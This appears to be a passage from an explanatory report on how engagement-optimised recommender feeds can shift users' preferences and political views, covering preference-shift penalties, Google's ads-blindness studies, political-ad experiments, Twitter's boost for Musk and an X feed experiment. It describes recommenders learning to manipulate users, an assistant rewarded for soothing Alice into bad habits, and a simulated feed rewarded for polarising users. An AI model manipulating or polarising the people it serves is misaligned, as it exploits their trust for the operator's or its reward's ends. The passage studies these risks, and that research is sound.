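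The method starts from logs of what earlier recommenders showed and what people chose. A transformer estimates a user's current preferences from her history. Nobody can observe those preferences to check the estimate, so the researchers combine it with an assumed rule for how people choose. Training then adjusts the model until the combination predicts her next choice well.

The trained model can then simulate how users would respond to a recommender that no real user has used. The recommender shows a simulated user some posts, the model predicts which one she picks, and that pick is added to her history before the next round. Many runs give a forecast of how preferences would shift across the whole population.

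Next come the safe shifts. The researchers use two: no change at all from the user's initial preferences, and the change that would follow if she saw random recommendations. They call the second "natural preference shifts" and estimate it with the same model. The gap between the forecast and a safe shift is

*D* = Σₜ E[*x*ₜ · *u*ₜ − *x*ₜ · *s*ₜ]

Here *x*ₜ is the item the user picks at step *t* under the new recommender, *u*ₜ is her preferences by then, and *s*ₜ is the preferences she would have had under the safe shift. All three are lists of numbers. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives the item's value to a person with those preferences. E is the average over simulated runs. In words, the formula adds up how much more she values each item she picks than she would have if she had changed only in the trusted way.

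If a user picks a post about an argument over rent that is worth 0.9 to her now but would have been worth 0.3 under the safe shift, that post adds 0.6 to the gap. Ten such posts add 6.

Finally, the researchers penalise the gap in training. With the weights they chose, the reward for each picked item amounts to the sum of its scores under the user's current preferences, her initial preferences and the preferences she would have had under random recommendations. The system can still earn reward from a new taste, but it earns more from items she would have liked anyway.

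### The simulated result

The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. The users began with similar tastes and chose partly at random. Their choices were less random in certain regions of taste, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. This setup reproduces Russell's argument that a system gains by making people more predictable. A reinforcement-learning recommender moved users far from their initial preferences and concentrated them in one region, and a myopic recommender did the same to a smaller degree.

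The table gives the average total score over a run, judged by each set of preferences. (The last column differs slightly from the sum of the others because of rounding.)

| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random feed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
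| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning did 35% worse on total score than the myopic policy, which did 40% worse than penalised reinforcement learning. These percentages do not measure harm, and the penalised policy should score highest because the total is the quantity it was trained to increase. The separate columns are more informative. They show that ordinary reinforcement learning earned the most engagement, but that what users chose was worth about zero to them when judged by their initial preferences.

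The penalty also reduced engagement (the column for current preferences) by about 30% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning and by about 8% compared with the myopic policy. The paper describes the loss as slight, but Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in app stay time as meaningful, and few companies would willingly accept a loss near this size.

These figures also come from training and scoring with the simulated users' true behaviour, which a company would not have. When the researchers instead used the model learned from logs for both, the penalised policy still ranked above the ordinary one. But in this test the learned model greatly overestimated the ordinary policy, the one that most needed checking, giving it a total of 7.17 when its true total was 3.36. The estimate for the penalised policy was close, at 15.15 against a true total of 15.52.

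The researchers also acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change users. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect such a change, but it does not measure how often real feeds cause one.

### Is a random feed natural?

Ideally, "natural" change would mean how a person's preferences would develop if she could see all content, take it in and decide for herself. No company has data on such a person, so Carroll, Dragan and colleagues settled for random recommendations, which at least remove the recommender's choices.

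A random feed also influences users. In their simulation, it moved them in the opposite direction from the other recommenders. Its effects depend on the catalogue too. If half the posts on a platform are furious, half of a random feed will be furious, which will affect how the "natural" user develops. Carroll, Chan and colleagues list other baselines, such as a feed in reverse chronological order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. Judgements of the same feed could differ depending on the baseline. And if people would have become more polarised without the recommender, a policy that kept them close to that path would score well.

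Another problem is that the experiment assumes a user's chance of picking an item rises exponentially with its value to her. Some such assumption is hard to avoid, because the logs contain only choices. If someone starts to click on every post about rents, she may care more about rents, or care as much as before and act on it more consistently. When the researchers gave the model a somewhat wrong rule, its estimates of preferences were still almost as good as the best possible ones. Its predictions of choices got worse, which a company could notice and use to improve the rule. These results are encouraging, but real people may depart from the assumed rule in ways the test did not cover.

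The chess player values chess clips far more than she would have under either safe shift, so the gap may be as large for her as for the woman whose politics hardened. The method would flag both feeds. The researchers accept this because their list of safe shifts is deliberately incomplete and a large gap only means that someone should investigate. The method may find no gap for the man who watches until one in the morning. If he was just as susceptible at the start, the videos score as highly under his "initial preferences" as under his current ones. The method defines a preference as whatever explains a person's choices in the moment, and the researchers list its failure to capture long-term preferences as a limitation.

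### The earlier self and the later self

Even if we could measure someone's preferences perfectly, we would still have to decide which ones to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then eat badly but feel content, and she would approve of the assistant's influence even though it would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

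The researchers describe such cases by extending the Markov decision process, which ordinarily has one fixed reward function. In their version, the reward for an action is *R*_θ, where θ stands for everything that affects how the person judges the action, including her beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change θ. The researchers call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every θ she could come to have. Knowing θ exactly at every step would not remove the ambiguity.

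They then compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts. Bob, who appears in several rows of the table, is the man from their earlier example who hated conspiracy theories until the system made him believe them.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person as she is at each moment | The system converts Bob, because his later enjoyment outweighs his first dislike |
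| The person at the end | The system may do anything that she will approve of afterwards, so it converts Bob even on a horizon of one step |
| The person at the start | If Bob starts out as a believer, the system keeps him one and pulls him back if he changes his mind |
| The person she would have become without the system | The system cannot help her do better than that |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | In most of the examples, only doing nothing is allowed |
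| The person now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One privileged version of her, such as a better-informed one | Somebody has to choose that version |
| Every version she could become, each of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come closest to the first row.

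We cannot tell from the mathematics which row is right, because the same numbers can describe a different situation. Suppose Bob hates exercise, rates the first session at −100 and rates every later one at +100. The structure is the same as before, but most people would now think the system did him a favour. Carroll, Foote and colleagues also point out that changing the narrative around an example can make the influence in it seem desirable.

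The last row is the researchers' own proposal. It is the most cautious about harm to any version of the person, but it also gives each version a veto. Suppose the chess player would at first have rated every chess clip at −0.1, because the game bored her slightly, and now rates each one at +1. Her earlier self would rather see no clips than a hundred chess clips, so the rule forbids them. The researchers admit this weakness, and suggest that if no action passes the test, designers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

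In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran object that the rule would often recommend inaction in practice. Besides the cap on influence mentioned earlier, they would require that the person does not reject what happened when looking back on it. The chess player easily meets this requirement, but so does Bob, who is now glad to know the truth about everything, so the requirement isn't enough without the cap. Setting the cap again requires a judgement about how much change is too much.

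Some cases are difficult because it is unclear whether the person changed. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix offered her more and more series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". If the recommendations helped her notice something already true, she had no contrary earlier preference to protect. Brown thinks feeds can help people understand themselves in this way, but only reliably if they show why they recommend each item. He imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, concludes that she must behave like one, and then limits contact with her conservative relatives. The posts had in fact been selected based on her neighbourhood. Nobody tried to change her, but she drew a false conclusion about herself because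 she couldn't see why she was shown them.

### Clicks and considered wishes

The man who regrets his evenings has conflicting preferences at the same time, and they have not changed over the months. Brown describes such conflicts using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires (what a person spontaneously wants) and second-order desires (what a person wants to want). A smoker, for example, may crave a cigarette and wish he didn't.

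A log of behaviour is poor evidence of second-order desires. Brown imagines skipping one video and then stopping at another for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos and want more, or this one may have caught his eye even though he thinks it a waste of time. He may have hated it, or he may not have been watching because his spouse was talking to him. The system will probably show him more of the same in each case. Brown concludes that feeds built on such signals frustrate users' second-order desires by design, even if nobody intends to manipulate anyone.

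Some evidence suggests that the conflict is common. Brown cites an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set hard-to-override screen-time limits on their phones. Though the researchers offered no reward, 78% of participants set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People content with their habits would have had little reason to set such limits.

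Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, suggests why feeds might favour impulse even without planning. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent than considered judgements, so they are easier to predict, and a system that learns to predict behaviour will mostly learn about them. This resembles Russell's argument that predictable users are profitable, but it doesn't require users to become more predictable, because the system only has to learn which of their behaviour is already predictable. The paper offers a framework and a research agenda, so the explanation still needs testing.

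A user could try to train the feed by refusing items she wishes she didn't want. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out how much patience this takes. In the model, a deliberate part of the user's mind decides whether to start an item, and an impulsive part determines how long she stays. The feed learns from her decisions and is designed to keep her engaged for as long as possible. One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting.

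Suppose calm music is worth 1.0 to her and the singer 0.8. If enough other listeners really do prefer the singer, the feed will keep playing the singer's songs unless she turns them down. Each refusal costs her the 0.8 she would have enjoyed now, and she gains only 0.2 at each later step when the feed plays calm music instead. By Shirali's formula, refusing is worthwhile only if she looks ahead further than

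*r*_calm / (*r*_calm − *r*_singer) = 1.0 / 0.2 = 5 steps

If the singer were worth 0.95 to her, she would have to look 20 steps ahead. A listener with a shorter horizon accepts the tempting songs every time, and the feed has then aligned her with its objective rather than being aligned with hers. She has to look furthest ahead when the tempting item is almost as good as the one she wants, because each time she refuses it she gives up nearly as much as she hopes to get.

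A button like X's "not interested" option makes this easier by letting her signal disinterest with a little effort, such as an extra click. If the singer holds her attention for twice as long as calm music and using the button lowers her payoff by 0.05, the required horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.25. Shirali's model assumes that users know what is good for them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves, so these numbers are more useful for comparison than for forecasting.

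An alternative is to ask people what they want. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and build the answer into its recommendations. It could also ask them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults in the United States, found that ranking by stated preferences was a promising complement to ranking by engagement. But *Compass* (2026) notes that feeds that learn from behaviour keep people on a platform longer than chronological ones. Users' answers may therefore conflict with a company's interest in keeping them there.

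Stated preferences also need interpreting. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that ranks posts by the values people report in a survey, and cautions that these values may not match what people want to see. For example, someone can value humility without wanting to read about it. Kanwal and Tran add that people's expressed preferences vary with the wording of a question and with whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A survey about what someone wants from her feed may therefore partly shape the preferences it records.

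## How a feed differs from advertising and from propaganda

Advertisers and propagandists tried to change people's minds long before feeds existed. An advertiser pays to show people a message, usually to sell them something. A propagandist spreads a political message through channels that a government or party controls or can buy. If feeds only do the same thing faster, describing them as optimisation loops adds little to long-standing criticism of advertising and propaganda.

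The table compares an ordinary advertisement, such as a billboard, with a targeted online ad, a feed ranked for engagement, and a feed whose operator deliberately uses it to steer users.

| | Ordinary ad | Targeted online ad | Engagement-ranked feed | Feed run for deliberate steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The advertiser | The advertiser, within the platform's auction | The platform, which wants engagement | An operator who wants a certain opinion or behaviour |
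| Who writes the message? | The advertiser | The advertiser | Mostly other users and publishers | Mostly other users and publishers |
| Does it carry a label? | Usually obvious | Usually marked as sponsored | No label explains why a post appears | No |
| How fast does the response return? | Weeks, through sales | Seconds for a click, longer for a purchase | Seconds | Seconds for clicks, longer for opinions |
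| Does this person's response decide the next message? | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| How much of her information does it cover? | A few messages among many | The ad slots | Nearly everything she sees in the app | Nearly everything she sees in the app |

An advertiser writes the message and usually puts a name to it, so the reader knows somebody wants something from her and can discount what she reads. A feed chooses among posts that other people wrote for their own reasons. A friend's angry post about rents doesn't raise the same suspicion, even if the system picked it from several thousand candidates. The last two columns also look almost the same to the user, because she can't tell from her screen whether the operator wants her to hold a particular opinion.

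Whoever ranks a feed chooses far more of what people see than all political advertisers combined. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) counted the political ads that people saw in the six weeks before the 2020 US election. The average Facebook user in their control group saw 23 a week, and half saw about nine or fewer. When Fortune (2024) tested X with new accounts, its testers scrolled past roughly 60 to 100 posts in five minutes, more than the number of political ads the average Facebook user saw in a week. The comparison is rough because most posts have nothing to do with politics.

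### Learning systems deliver ads too

The line between the second and third columns is blurred. An advertiser on Facebook can upload a list of people to reach, target people who have visited its website, or ask for a "lookalike" audience of users whom Facebook's algorithm identifies as similar to those on a list. The platform's software then decides which ad each person sees next. This software is a ranking system trained on behaviour, and it differs from the one that orders posts mainly in the items it can select.

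Targeting ads with personal data substantially changes how people respond to them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 Facebook users a browser extension that either hid most ads or replaced targeted ads with untargeted ones. Without targeting, people clicked on far fewer ads, and their engagement fell in the long run. Hiding 82% of the ads increased the time people spent on Facebook by only 6%, so most users seem to tolerate ads easily.

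LinkedIn shows ads and ordinary posts in one feed. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) describe engagement and revenue as goals that often conflict. They designed experiments to track how members' behaviour changed over time under different ad levels. A company that runs such a feed already has to consider how the mix of ads and posts will affect its users over time.

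Feeds and advertising still differ in price. In the 2020 study, a political ad cost about 2.5 cents each time it appeared. A platform pays nobody to move a post up its own feed, and loses only the engagement that a more clickable post would have brought.

### Ads blindness

Hohnhold and colleagues' research on Google's search ads is the best-documented case of a company measuring how its own system changed people. People who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads, which the researchers call "ads blindness".

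An ordinary A/B test measures the immediate effect of new ads together with the effect of habits people slowly learn from them, which is usually much smaller. The team found it practically impossible to separate the two effects with statistical modelling, because seasonal changes in the immediate effect could hide the learned one. Instead, they showed one group of browsers the new ads for a long period, typically about three months, while another group received the old ones. Then both groups received the same ads, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had seen earlier. To track how the habits formed, the team also compared the first group with people who had only just begun to see the new ads.

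zdgroff's objection was that noise would hide any gain from changing people. Google's engineers met that problem and got round it with a better experiment. They followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, and in each case people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly.

Without such a measurement, a company can mistake a short-term gain for a lasting one, as an invented example shows. Suppose a search page carries two ads, and users click on each with probability 5%, so 100 pages bring 10 clicks. The company doubles the number of ads, and 100 pages now bring 20 clicks. But users lose interest, and after *t* days the probability has fallen to 2% + 3% × e^(−*t*/30). A two-week test would show an average of 17.6 clicks per 100 pages, a gain of 76%. After about 54 days, clicks are back to 10 per 100 pages, and in the long run they fall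 to 8.

In 2011 Google used what it had learned to add the long-term effect of showing each ad to the formula that decides which search ads appear and in what order. The findings also led it to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

Google measured how its system changed people and then optimised the system with that in mind, which is a mild form of the loop that safety researchers worry about. The loop ran slowly because each long study added only one data point to the model that Google used to predict such changes. The team measured changes in one habit, clicking on ads, for whole groups of users and never for individuals, and the data contained nothing about users' beliefs.

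### What political ads did in 2020

The best evidence on beliefs is Allcott and colleagues' experiment. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, but the lead academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. The researchers randomly assigned 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users to groups. For one group on each platform, Meta replaced every political ad in the feed with other ads for the last six weeks of the campaign. For another Facebook group, it removed only "list-targeted" ads, which relied on data from the advertiser, such as uploaded lists and lookalike audiences.

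Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election, participation, turnout, opinions of the candidates or the vote. The same held for Democrats and Republicans separately, and for people who would have seen the most ads. The estimates were fairly precise. For polarisation, the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.043 standard deviations. They cite an estimate that Americans' hostility towards the other party has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so six weeks of ads might have increased polarisation by as much as two years of that growth without the study detecting it.

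One exception to the pattern was that removing only the targeted ads seemed to raise the vote for Trump slightly. The effect was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested, and removing all the ads had no similar effect. Allcott and colleagues think the result was probably chance.

The campaigns also did less persuading than people tend to assume. Between 73% and 90% of presidential ads on Facebook were list-targeted, depending on how the researchers classified them, but this targeting mostly reached people who already agreed. Democrats mostly saw Democratic ads and Republicans mostly saw Republican ones, while undecided people saw fewer ads than those who had decided. About 46% of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw asked for donations, and 26% tried to persuade.

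The results rule out more than 30 net votes per $1,000 of extra spending on a party's ads, but an earlier study estimated that television advertising gains only about 6 net votes for the same amount. An online campaign could therefore have been as cost-effective as television, or more so, without the experiment detecting it.

### Whether small ad effects count against the worry

These results make Chollet's bolder statements harder to believe. American political advertisers spent $1.6 billion on digital ads in 2020 and used personal data and learning systems to deliver them. If a well-chosen message could easily change someone's politics, six weeks without such messages should have made a difference that a study this size would detect.

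The results of the political-ad experiment are weaker evidence about a feed, partly because ads fill few of its slots and come from a sponsor whom the reader can distrust. The experiment also replaced only political ads, so people in every group still saw political posts. It covered the last weeks of a bitter, heavily reported campaign, when few people were still making up their minds. Allcott and colleagues note that ads might have more effect earlier in a campaign or in a less polarised election.

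An operator who steered a whole population in one direction would also need only a small effect. If a feed persuaded one in 200 of ten million voters to switch sides, those 50,000 people could decide a close election. On the experiment's scale, where a vote for Trump counts as 1 and a vote for Biden as −1, the average would move by 0.01, too little for the experiment to detect.

The ad evidence weakens Russell's argument less, because his argument is about what people click on and doesn't depend on changing how they vote. Google found that people's clicking habits respond to what a system has shown them before. Together, the studies suggest that a platform can change people's habits in its app within months, but that votes hardly change late in a campaign.

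### One front page or a million

Newspapers and television adjusted their content to sales and ratings long before feeds existed. An editor whose paper sells better with crime on the front page will put crime there more often, and regular readers may come to believe that crime is rising. This feedback loop influences people as a side effect, without any software. Governments have also run newspapers and broadcasters as propaganda for generations, to influence people much more deliberately than any engagement formula does.

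A newspaper editor prints one front page for everybody and learns from sales only what readers like on average. Because everyone can see the same page, critics can argue about it. A feed makes a different page for each user and learns from that user's reaction to it, so there is no common page for anyone to criticise.

Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, worked out what a propagandist might gain from this. In their model each person's opinion *x* lies between −1 and 1, and the operator wants everyone at 1. At each step, people move partly towards their neighbours' opinions and partly towards

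*u* × e^(−α(*u* − *x*)²)

where *u* is the opinion in the message and α sets how quickly people reject a message that is far from their own view. This represents confirmation bias, the tendency to favour views close to one's own.

A more extreme broadcast can achieve much less than a moderate one. When α = 4 and everyone starts at 0, a message of 0.7 broadcast to the whole population gradually moves everyone to 0.7. If the operator broadcasts 0.9, the message is too far from what people think, and they settle at about 0.05. This happens because a second resting point, far from the operator's message, appears when the message is above about 0.78.

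Personal messages avoid this problem. By the same formula, a message at about 0.35 moves a person at 0 the furthest, and a message at about 0.68 moves someone who has reached 0.5 the furthest. The operator keeps each message a little ahead of the person's position as she moves. Grünter and colleagues proved that a greedy rule, which makes the best immediate move at every step, reaches the target in the shortest time from any starting point.

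A short horizon doesn't protect users from an operator who rewards the system for moving them towards an opinion. The change in the user is then the immediate reward, so even a myopic system will optimise for it.

However, the broadcast backfires because of an odd feature of the model. A person who rejects a message moves towards 0, whereas a real reader might ignore it and stay where she was. If rejected messages had no effect, an extreme broadcast would work slowly but would not leave people stuck near the middle. The personal strategy also requires the operator to know each person's position.

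### A newsfeed or a search engine

In a Twitter thread in March 2018, during the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Chollet argued that if Facebook decides over many years which news a person sees, whose political posts reach her and who sees hers, it "is, in effect, in control of your political beliefs". The journalist Glenn Greenwald shared the thread, adding that Google also exploited AI with little oversight. Chollet, who worked at Google, called this lazy thinking, Nautilus reported. He thought almost none of his argument applied to Google, and very little of it to Twitter.

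A feed differs from a search engine in two ways. Someone who uses a search engine brings her own question, so the engine can slant the answer but usually not the subject, whereas a feed selects the subject too and can introduce one she had never thought about. Unlike a search engine, a feed also determines who sees her posts, and so how much approval she gets for them.

Filippo Menczer, who studies misinformation at Indiana University, told Nautilus that search engines were not entirely innocent either, because they also try to predict what will engage people and use popularity to rank results. The Verge's *If Facebook controls your mind* called Chollet's distinction between Facebook and other technology companies weak and said that he underestimated how hard it is to change minds.

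The distinction works better between products than between companies. Google owns YouTube, whose recommender from that same year came closer to full reinforcement learning than any other feed discussed earlier. Twitter, which Chollet largely cleared, later drew the most detailed reports of an owner changing the ranking for himself.

### A simulated feed with a political goal

Kasirzadeh and Evans had shown that a simulated recommender could polarise users when it was rewarded only for clicks. In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) asked what would happen if the operator wanted to change users' political views and wrote that goal into the reward.

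Each simulated user has a political position between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Posts come in seven categories, from far left to far right. A user is more likely to click on posts near her own position, and she may leave for good if the feed shows her too many that she doesn't like. When she sees a post, her position moves in proportion to

*d*(1 − *d*²)

where *d* is the post's position minus hers. If the two are less than 1 apart she moves towards the post, and if they are further apart she moves away from it. A user at −0.2 who sees a post at 0.3 moves right, while a user at −0.6 who sees a post at 0.8 moves further left. A new user doesn't move at all. Her opinions become easier to change as she clicks on more posts, which stands for growing trust in the platform.

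The recommender's only inputs are the categories of the last 100 posts it showed a user and whether she clicked on them, so it never observes her position. Sparr trained three versions with deep Q-learning, the method Facebook used for notifications. The ordinary version earned a point for every click. The polarising version earned points only for clicks on far-left and far-right posts, and the depolarising version only for clicks on centrist and mildly partisan ones. All three lost a point when a user left. Sparr then ran each version on the same 1,000 users for up to 500 posts, along with a random feed and a simple hand-written rule that tries different categories and then sticks with the one that gets the most clicks.

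| Recommender | Posts clicked | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Hand-written rule | 61% | 20% |
| Ordinary reward | 60% | 15% |
| Polarising reward | 59% | 18% |
| Depolarising reward | 51% | 23% |

The polarising version drove users into two groups, at about −0.8 and 0.8. It first showed people slightly to one side of the centre posts they already agreed with, which built trust, and then moved on to extreme ones. Centrists were the hardest to shift, and almost half of them left. The depolarising version drew most people towards the centre and stopped once they were willing to click on mildly partisan posts. It moved far-right users towards the centre gradually, by showing them right-wing posts that were less extreme.

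The ordinary version also changed people's views, gathering them around −0.5 and 0.25, close to where the two main groups had started. This reduced extreme views but widened the average distance between users. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) reports a related result from a mathematical model of an operator that wants both high engagement and low polarisation. If the operator gives engagement too much weight, the system can become unstable and defeat its designers' aims.

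The most worrying thing about Sparr's method is its simplicity. The recommender needed only clicks and a political label for each post, not a measure of what people think. The operator only had to change which clicks earned a point.

Sparr considers the loss of clicks and users a strong argument against deploying such a system. That seems right for the depolarising version, but the polarising one lost only one percentage point of clicks and three of users compared with the ordinary version. A company that depends on engagement would notice a loss of that size, but an owner with a political aim might well accept it.

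The simulation is poor evidence about how far real people's opinions would move. It contains no data from real users, and the rule for changing opinions is an assumption that makes large shifts possible. The simulated users have no friends, newspapers or other sources of opinion to pull them back. Sparr says the thesis doesn't show that anyone is doing this now, or even that current technology could. The system was also rewarded for clicks on certain posts, so with real people, the version that "succeeded" might only have found those who enjoy extreme posts without believing them.

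An outsider might also try to steer people through a feed that somebody else runs. *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2024) simulates a recommender that only connects users with similar opinions, while outside "propagators" use reinforcement learning to move the group towards a chosen opinion with the least effort. This is closer to traditional propaganda, because the propagator has to supply the influence and can't change the ranking.

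### Operators who changed the ranking

Fear that an owner might use a feed in this way helped produce the American law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app. The evidence that owners do change rankings for their own ends varies widely in quality.

The firmest evidence comes from companies' own code and papers, as with X's filter for Brazil's elections and Kuaishou's penalty on content farms. Companies have also made open decisions about political ads. Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, announced that the company would not run them in 2020. Meta stopped serving them around Election Day that year, which surprised its academic partners and cut short their experiment. These cases show that operators do favour or remove whole kinds of content. Each had a stated purpose, and none amounts to a secret attempt to move opinion.

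In February 2023, Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* used interviews and internal documents to describe what happened after Musk's post about the Super Bowl did worse than President Biden's. At 2:36 that Monday morning, Musk's cousin James sent Twitter's engineers an urgent request for help with "an issue with engagement". According to Neowin's summary of the report, about 80 engineers worked on the problem. They found that Musk's posts were appearing about half as often as they expected, and changed the code to multiply his posts' scores by 1,000 and let them bypass the usual filters. Engineers called this the "power user multiplier". Futurism reported that the company later lowered it but kept it in place.

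Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’* that Musk called the article "bogus" and said Twitter would sue a "disgruntled employee" whom he blamed for it. Musk also posted jokes about force-feeding his tweets to users. There is strong evidence from documents and several witnesses that the engineers did change the ranking, though nobody outside the company could check the code at the time. Platformer described the aim as a bigger audience for Musk. The reports contain no measurement of whether the extra exposure changed anyone's opinions.

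A month later, Platformer reported that Twitter had been giving extra visibility to a list of 35 accounts. According to Fortune (2023), the list included Musk, the basketball player LeBron James, the investor Marc Andreessen and the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Engineers had originally made the list to see how algorithm changes affected users' interactions with prominent accounts. If the report is right, Twitter chose by hand which accounts to show people more often, but the list's political mix makes it hard to see as an effort to promote one party.

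Fortune's 2024 test gives grounds to suspect that X was boosting Musk's posts, but doesn't prove it. In late October, days before the presidential election, its testers created 12 accounts with interests such as fashion, business and sport, and used each for five minutes a day over five days. A post from Musk was among the first three in two-thirds of the sessions, and no other account appeared as often. Eight of the accounts got no posts from him on the first day but got them on every later day, and increasingly often. A hidden boost could produce this pattern, but so could an ordinary engagement formula, which has little data on a new user and may fall back on whatever is most popular with everyone else. The testers would have needed the weights X was using that week, or a comparison with other accounts whose posts drew as much engagement as Musk's, to tell which explanation was right.

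## What experiments on real feeds have found

People who argue about feeds often conflate three questions: whether a feed changes its users, whether ranking posts by engagement causes the change rather than something else about the feed, and whether a system has learned to cause the change because doing so increases its reward. Chollet's argument requires only that feeds can change people, since an operator supplies the goal, while Russell's requires a yes to all three.

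Researchers can test whether a feed changes people by giving randomly chosen users a different feed and surveying everyone afterwards. They can attribute a change to engagement ranking only if the feeds differ in that respect and in little else. To show that a system learned to change people because doing so increased its reward, they would have to examine what its training rewarded, which user surveys can't reveal. Almost all the published field evidence is about users and rankings rather than what systems have learned.

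In the experiment that made this kind of research notorious, Facebook left some emotional posts out of the feeds of nearly 690,000 people for a week in January 2012 without telling them. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014) that people who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones in their own posts, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The differences were at most about one word in a thousand. The feed did affect what people wrote, but word counts are a crude measure of mood, and people may simply match the tone of what they have just read. The experiment also didn't test the effect of ranking posts for engagement, because the researchers chose which posts to leave out.

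### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better test of a feed as it actually runs. X lets users choose between the "For You" feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help. In July 2023 the polling firm YouGov recruited active X users in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed a second survey.

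This was in effect two experiments. About three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed, so the only possible change for them was to turn it off. The other 1,206 had been using the chronological feed, and about half of them turned the algorithm on. The table gives the results for all four groups.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Chronological throughout | Turned algorithm on | Algorithmic throughout | Turned algorithm off |
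|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Priority given to issues Republicans favour | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

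Turning the algorithm on raised the priority people gave to inflation, immigration and crime by 4.7 percentage points. It raised the share who rejected the criminal investigations into Donald Trump by 5.5 points, and it made people 7.4 points less likely to view Zelensky positively. Because the researchers had asked many questions, they also combined all the answers on policy and current events into one index, which moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning the algorithm off did not detectably change any of these outcomes.

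The feed seems to have changed what people thought about that summer's news, but neither switch had a detectable effect on party allegiance or on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are too rigid to shift in a few weeks. Opinions shifted mainly among Republicans and independents and hardly at all among Democrats, although the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

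The third column of the table shows that, after seven weeks, people who had turned the algorithm on gave much the same answers as people who had been using it all along. This is weak evidence that the algorithm changes people fairly early and that the change lasts, because the two groups had originally chosen different feeds. Users of the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to be white, and they used X more often.

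The researchers offered participants a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. From the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, the share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, while the share of liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. The largest change was in posts from news organisations, which fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, while posts from political activists and entertainers took up more of the feed. Opinion might have shifted because people saw more conservative posts, fewer posts from news organisations, or both, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

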